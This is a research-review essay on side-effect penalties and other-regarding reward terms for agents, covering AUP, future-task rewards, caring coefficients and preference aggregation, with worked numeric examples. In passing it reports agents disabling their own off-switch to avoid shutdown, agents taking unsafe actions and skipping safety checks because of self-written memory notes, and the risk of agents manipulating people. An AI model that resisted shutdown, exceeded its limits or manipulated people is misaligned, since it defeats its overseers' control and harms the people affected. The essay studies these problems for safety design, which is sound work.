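The terms that count other agents' future returns distinguish theft from repairs, but copying the key doesn't change them. A copied key does no harm until the robot uses it to lock people out or to get at their things. In Alamdari and colleagues' setting, the others' value functions cover only what happens after the robot has finished acting, so they leave out anything it might do later with the key. To penalize the copying, the designer would need a model that predicts how the robot will use its new power and who will be worse off as a result.

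*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that one agent's power need not reduce another's, but that it must do so at least partly when the agents want different things and won't defer to each other. AUP's penalty on gains is therefore most useful against an agent whose goals conflict with people's, and it only discourages the repair when everyone wants the doors open.

In one AUP test, the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. The full version of AUP left the switch alone. A version that counted only losses disabled it, and so did relative reachability, because staying on is not a loss. A term that counts other agents' future returns would discourage disabling the switch only if keeping the agent on would leave one of those others worse off.

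The version of AUP that compares only one step ahead also disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. Disabling the switch immediately preserves a value of 10. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so doing nothing has a value of 9. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would soon be off for good if it never disabled the switch. The full version simulates doing nothing for several more steps, by which time the agent is off, so its penalty includes most of the value gained by disabling the switch.

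AUP doesn't distinguish good uses of power from bad ones. Schimpf and Fluri argue that an AI may have to take drastic action, for instance to stop another AI from doing enormous damage, and that a penalty on all large effects would prevent such action. Most household robots will never need that much power, so for them the penalty on repairing doors is the more practical disadvantage.

On AXRP, Turner suggested that a designer could penalize large increases in the agent's ability to pursue its main goal, but not actual progress toward that goal. A widget-making robot could then make any number of widgets with its existing machines without penalty, but it would lose reward for acquiring ten more factories. Turner thought only that there was a chance this could work.

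### A person's choice and the wind

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which lets it avoid undoing its own work but has a related weakness. Turner and colleagues chose this comparison partly because people may respond to what the agent has done. If people dislike it and step in, their response becomes part of the new default, and the agent has no incentive to resist it.

The agent's actions can also affect what the wind does. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, wind blows in through the open front door and knocks over a vase. Suppose that in another house, a resident is waiting for the door to open so they can take the vase out and give it to a friend. In both houses, leaving the door open leads to a state in which the robot can no longer use the vase. A Markov decision process records only the probabilities of such changes, so the robot can't distinguish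 the two cases.

| What happens if the door stays open | Comparison with doing nothing now | Comparison with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| The wind breaks the vase | no reason to close the door | a reason to close it |
| A resident gives the vase away | no reason to close the door | a reason to shut the resident in |

Each comparison gives the right behaviour in one house and the wrong behaviour in the other. Looking further ahead makes the stepwise comparison worse. Suppose the penalty for losing the vase is 0.2. AUP penalizes the robot 0.2 for opening the door, because the robot predicts that the vase will break. If the robot then closes the door, AUP penalizes it another 0.2, because saving the vase is also a change compared with doing nothing. A robot that correctly closes the door therefore receives a total penalty of 0.4, while one that leaves it open receives 0.2.

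Filan raised two possible remedies on AXRP. The designer could mark some parts of the environment, such as the resident but not the wind, as agents whose choices the robot should respect. Or the robot could offset the effects of steps it took only to reach its goal, such as opening the door, but not the effects of the goal itself. Turner thought either might work for practical purposes, but expected both to get messy and to fail in unusual cases.

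An other-regarding term already treats people and the wind differently, because only people have value functions. If the resident would gain more from giving the vase away than anyone else would lose, the robot leaves the door open. If the wind would break the vase, the robot closes the door, because the owner would lose and nobody would gain. This works only if the resident is among the agents whose returns are counted and the designer has described the resident's wishes correctly. The designer must also count what the resident gains while the robot is still working, as with the diner's meal.

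Comparing a robot's actions with doing nothing can also miss harm that the robot causes by being there. A robot standing in a narrow corridor blocks everyone behind it, but comparing its behavior with standing still shows no effect. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an absent agent from one that is present and does nothing. In their method, each agent estimates another agent's impact by removing that agent from a learned model of the environment.

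They used these estimates to help agents cooperate rather than to penalize side effects. Each agent compares its own reward with every other agent's, scaled by how much that other agent has influenced the situation, and loses reward if its own is higher. In a river-cleaning game, agents trained this way earned 54% more in total than agents that compared rewards without the scaling. The experiment tested the scaling as a whole, so it doesn't show whether an agent's absence is a better baseline than its inaction.

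### When other agents adapt

In all of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, the others keep to their policies whatever the robot does. Suppose washing a pan takes three steps, whether the robot or the next student does it. Once the students learn that the robot always washes up, they stop doing so themselves. The robot then has to wash the pan before cooking as well as after, which takes six steps instead of three. A value function based on the students' old habits would not have predicted this.

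*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that interactions between adaptive agents can be difficult to predict or control, and can lead to runaway effects. If policies are fixed, only actions and the environment change over time, but adaptive agents' policies change too. Each agent's best behaviour then depends on what the others are learning.

An agent that adapts to others can also be easy to exploit. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) first trained an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during an episode and respond in its own best interest. The paper then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. These agents were selfish, so the experiment doesn't test a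 caring coefficient, but a considerate robot that adjusts to others may also be at risk of exploitation.

If all the agents are considerate, a designer needs to know how considerate they have to be. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured this by having each agent keep a share *s* of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With *n* agents, each one then acts as if it had a coefficient of 1 for itself and the following coefficient for every other agent:

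(1 − s) / ((n − 1) × s)

In one of their games, Commons Harvest, agents pick apples from several patches. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, but if an agent takes the last one, the patch stays bare for good. When agents kept their whole reward, groups of two to four managed the patches well, while groups of five to seven picked them bare. Willis and colleagues started from the selfish groups of seven and gradually reduced *s*.

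| Share each agent keeps | Coefficient for each other agent | Total reward in Commons Harvest | Total reward in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Clean Up, another version of the river game, three of the selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode. They left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped new apples from growing. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

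In Craft-World, the only learning agent returned the key at any coefficient above 0. In Commons Harvest, seven selfish agents did not change their habits at a coefficient of 0.33. Agents that had previously trained alone needed slightly less sharing to learn to cooperate, so part of the threshold comes from the difficulty of unlearning selfish behaviour. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the river game, where two agents contributed more as the weight on their own reward fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

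Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward in Externality Mushrooms, a third game in Willis and colleagues' tests. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everyone.

A designer who controls only one robot can't make everyone else considerate. When a considerate self-driving car leaves a crowded road, that road becomes more attractive and selfish drivers may take its place. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that in some road networks a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can cause more congestion than selfish traffic alone. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as that share approaches none or all. These results don't predict what would happen in a typical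 city. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) studies when altruistic traffic is guaranteed to help.

When several robots cause harm together, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if one of them had done nothing also gives misleading penalties. Suppose two robots each leave a trolley in a corridor. One trolley leaves room to pass, but two block the way. If either robot had done nothing, the corridor would be open, so each is penalized for the whole loss. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* instead divides a joint penalty according to how each robot could have changed the outcome. This requires someone who can set the penalties of all the robots.

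The opposite error can occur in Commons Harvest. A future-task reward would give an agent there a reason to leave the last apple in a patch, since a bare patch rules out every future task that needs apples from it. With a reference state, this reason depends on what the other six agents would do. If they would have picked the patch bare while the agent stood still, the apples are gone in the reference state too, and the agent loses no future-task reward by taking the last one. If all seven agents had this reward, each could take the last apple without a penalty because the others would have taken it anyway.

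## What the designer must know, and about whom

A term that counts other agents' future returns always depends on a prediction of what those agents will do. A term that measures only the agent's own options needs no such prediction in a kitchen where the robot works alone, but in the apple-picking game it depends on a prediction of what the other agents will pick.

Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward requires knowledge of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, a distribution over future tasks, and a baseline policy. The agent learns the first from experience, and the designer supplies the other two. In their version, the task distribution is uniform. In the small grids, the agent could also estimate the effects of the baseline policy by recording what happened when it did nothing. It assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not yet tried doing nothing.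 The results were similar to those with an exact model.

A baseline is harder to supply when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The designer could write a safe default policy by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible.

The formula for Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward contains only value functions and their probabilities. This seems to require less knowledge, but somebody still has to work out the value functions. The table shows what this involves in the peanut example, where an allergic student may be unable to cook in a kitchen that is clean enough for the robot.

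| What the designer needs | Self-regarding term | Other-regarding term |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | nobody | a student with an allergy may come in |
| Abilities | the agent's own | the student can't cook where there are traces of peanut |
| Wants | a distribution over future tasks | the student will probably cook, not just fetch a drink |
| Behaviour | the agent takes the best route to each goal | whether the student would notice the traces, and what they would do then |
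| Comparison | a baseline policy | the starting state, and only in the decrease-only form |

### A break-even calculation

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. A robot has cleaned the kitchen, and disinfecting it would take one extra step. If the robot doesn't disinfect, a student with an allergy loses the equivalent of 20 steps, and other students lose nothing. With both caring coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the robot disinfects if

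p × 20 > 1

where *p* is the probability that the next student has an allergy. The break-even point is therefore 5%. In general, it is the cost of the precaution divided by α₂ times the loss it prevents.

The break-even point also depends on what the student would do. If the student would notice the traces and disinfect the kitchen in two steps, the loss is 2 instead of 20, and the robot should disinfect only if *p* is above 50%.

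An estimate on the wrong side of 5% reverses the robot's choice.

| True chance of an allergy | Robot's estimate | Robot's choice | Avoidable loss per visit, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | disinfects | 0 |
| 8% | 3% | does not disinfect | 0.6 |
| 8% | 0%, because the designer left the student out | does not disinfect | 0.6 |
| 3% | 8% | disinfects | 0.4 |

The average of 0.6 conceals who bears the loss. Over 100 visits, the robot saves 100 steps, and eight students lose 20 steps each.

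A larger caring coefficient can make up for an estimate that is too low. With an estimate of 3%, the robot disinfects once α₂ is above 1.67. No coefficient helps if the designer has left the student out, as with agent E in the mail room.

Needless disinfecting wastes at most one step per visit, while failing to disinfect can waste up to 19 more steps than it saves. A designer who is unsure should therefore round the estimate up. *Low impact agency* likewise recommends erring toward overestimating an action's impact, because an overestimate makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

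### Adding up different people's returns

The finite figure of 20 steps is the designer's judgement of how many of the robot's steps a student's meal is worth. In the original experiment, the allergic agent's step difference was infinite. If we took that literally, any chance of an allergy would justify any amount of disinfecting.

We can't find the right scale by watching people. As Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia point out in *Policy Aggregation* (2024), a person's best course of action stays the same if we double all their rewards. Yet the scale can determine what the robot does, as it did when we counted Chloe's output in paragraphs.

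Suppose the robot has time for one more job before it leaves the kitchen to Dana and Eli. The first two columns of numbers show each job's value to them, and bold type marks the robot's choice under each rule.

| Job | Dana | Eli | Sum | Lowest | Sum, with Eli's values × 10 | Lowest, with Eli's values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen the knives | 8 | 1 | **9** | 1 | 18 | **8** |
| Descale the kettle | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | **42** | 2 |
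| Wipe the worktop | 5 | 3 | 8 | **3** | 35 | 5 |

If we multiply Eli's values by 10, a robot that maximises the sum descales the kettle instead of sharpening the knives, even though Eli's order of preference hasn't changed.

Protecting the worst-off person doesn't avoid the problem. With the original values, that rule selects the worktop, which lowers the total by 1 but gives Eli 3 instead of 1. After the rescaling, Dana counts as the worst-off whichever job the robot does, so the robot sharpens the knives.

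A designer can also choose a rule between these two. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of rules called generalised p-means. To calculate one, we raise each person's return to the power *p*, take the average, and then take the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest return. With the original values, the robot switches from the knives to the worktop when *p* falls below about 0.67.

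One remedy for differences in scale is to give each person's worst option a value of 0 and their best a 1. The totals are then 1 for the knives, 1 for the kettle and 1.17 for the worktop, whatever scale Eli started with. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) deals with the same ambiguity by making each set of preference weights sum to 1.

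However, this treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. An allergic student who might lose 20 steps would count no more than a student who might lose one.

*Policy Aggregation* proposes rules based on rankings instead. For each person, the program calculates the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than the proposed one. The max-quantile rule maximises the lowest share. Another rule, based on the Borda count from voting theory, maximises the sum of the shares. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches a share of about 37% for everyone.

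The researchers tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse, and their rewards have different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. It was 0.44 when they maximised the sum of returns, 0.29 when they protected the worst-off, and 0.02 under both ranking rules. But before calculating the index, they converted everyone's returns to a scale from 0 to 1, which favours rules that ignore differences in scale. If one person really had ten times as much to lose, these results would not show that the ranking rules were fairer.

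Adding people's utilities is easier to justify if the utilities share a unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable when some change to the situation would add the same amount to everyone's utility. In the simulated kitchen, saving a step does this, because each step lowers every agent's utility by 1. With real students, saving a step would not add the same amount to everyone's utility if one of them were on crutches.

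Several units can be valid for the same people, and different units generally produce different rankings of the options. Caradonna and Raines study preferences over risky outcomes and prove that, if people's preferences are varied enough, every valid unit leads to one of three known rules or a combination of them. The designer still has to choose whether to add up expected utilities, add them up after putting them on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply them, or combine these rules.

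Even with better data about people, the designer must choose how to combine their preferences. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates this normative choice from the statistical task of learning each party's preferences.

A larger caring coefficient doesn't benefit everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about models that combine many people's preferences. Making such a model's preferences stronger helps people who tend to agree with it and harms those who tend to disagree. In the common room, where Ana and Ben want the heating up and Chloe wants it down, a robot with a higher α₂ would put more effort into turning the heating up, which would make Chloe too hot.

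With a negative coefficient, the same formula rewards the robot for harming others. If α₂ = −1, the robot in the break-even example would take an extra step to spread peanut over a disinfected worktop whenever the chance of an allergic student exceeded 5%. Alamdari and colleagues warned about this kind of misuse, and a more accurate model of people's weaknesses would let the robot do more harm. A negative weight on the future-task reward would also be destructive, but the robot would destroy its own options without targeting anyone in particular.

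### Judgements hidden in the list of tasks

Supporters of other-regarding terms can reply that a distribution over future tasks also contains judgements about what matters. Suppose the description of the kitchen records whether a mug has its handle and whether the drawer contains an adrenaline injector for severe allergic reactions. As with the vase and the milk, losing either one for good rules out half of the possible states, so a uniform distribution gives both losses the same penalty (ignoring distances). The robot therefore acts as if the handle and the injector mattered equally, though nobody decided that they do.

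Lindner and colleagues make a similar objection to impact measures that ignore value. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and loses reward in proportion to the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a larger mass of harmless waste, such as oxygen, the system chooses the toxic one. Adjusting the penalty doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if the penalty is high and still prefers the toxic reaction if it is lower.

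They conclude that the measure should reflect how good or bad each effect is, but acknowledge that a designer can get those values wrong too. If the designer instead learns the task distribution from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, the self-regarding term also depends on what people want. It still doesn't depend on what they can do, so it still wouldn't account for the allergy.

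*Low impact agency* gives a reason to think designers can learn what affects people more easily than what people value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, but not that it was good. The paper suggests using the highest estimate when people disagree about the size of an impact. The allergic student's estimate would then be enough to make the robot disinfect, no matter how many other students didn't care. But someone who minded every change could stop the robot from doing anything, and comparing the estimates still requires a common scale.

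### Learning about other people

A robot could estimate the chance of an allergy by watching who comes in. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen one student with an allergy and one without, and updates the proportion after every visit. After 19 visitors without an allergy, its estimate is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and it stops disinfecting. If the true chance is 8%, there is a 21% probability that none of the first 19 visitors has an allergy.

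People can teach an agent by stepping in when it makes a mistake. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reports good results with this method in experiments with people. The method assumes that people pay attention throughout training and always demonstrate the right action, and poor demonstrations damage learning. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that interventions alone don't fully specify what people want, and combines them with what the agent had learned before, though its experiments did not use human experts. Both methods have a further difficulty with the allergic student, who isn't in the kitchen when the robot contaminates it and so can't step in.

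A correction can also mean several things. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it may concern a single action, a wrong guess about the person's goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help that person will accept. Suppose a student objects when the robot opens a jar of peanut butter on the worktop. If the robot's description of the kitchen has no entry for traces of peanut, it may learn to open the jar elsewhere, but it can't learn to disinfect the worktop. So the agent also has to recognise when it can't represent what someone is trying to teach it.

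Language-model agents can generalise too far from what a user once asked for. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents doing routine coding chores wrote notes that turned a user's one-time requests into standing rules. In later situations with much higher stakes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of cases without the notes. With them, the rates rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7. A note written after a user had asked the agent to stop seeking confirmation also led it to skip safety checks it could have run by itself. The notes did about as much harm in everyday situations as in coding.

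An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by asking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* included test tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained models learned to ask. The paper suggests that agents need examples of good questions, since examples of bad actions did not teach them to ask.

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) gives language-model agents a way to predict how others will respond to what the agents say. The tests don't show how well the method predicts people's responses, because the partners are simulated and language models judge outcomes such as trust. The paper warns that an agent could use such predictions to pressure or manipulate people, which is the same danger that a negative caring coefficient poses.

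Agents may learn a lot about their users and still overlook everyone else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around one person. Chat systems usually assign all human input to a single "user", so an assistant may mistake a visitor's words for its owner's. It may also draw sensitive conclusions about people who never use it. The review included only studies that describe a risk, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

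Even a simple errand can affect many people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that orders supplies. An order affects the vendor, a rival vendor and the manufacturer, and may affect the safety of workers who use the product, though none of them authorised the agent to act. An agent that misreads a page may also repeat a bad order until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk who made the same mistake would place the order once.

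### Evidence that would favour each approach

None of these studies of language-model agents compares a self-regarding term with an other-regarding one. The proposed test with many kitchens and visitors would, and it should also record how often the agent's estimates fall on the right side of the break-even point. If they usually do, and the agent's choices stay the same under any reasonable scale for people's returns, that would favour an other-regarding term.

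The case for a self-regarding term depends more on how the environment works. Researchers could damage many simulated homes in different ways and calculate how much each change reduces the robot's options and how much it harms the residents. If the most harmful changes nearly always reduce the robot's options substantially, the designer doesn't need a model of the residents. The simulations would need to include residents with allergies and other needs that the robot doesn't share.

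It would also help to know how often designers leave people out. Before a robot goes into use, its designers could list everyone they expect it to affect and how. Researchers could later compare that list with people's complaints. If most complaints came from listed people about harms the designers had foreseen, that would support an other-regarding term. If many came from people who weren't listed, or concerned uses that weren't, the designers would have more reason to add a self-regarding term, provided the damage had also reduced the robot's own options.
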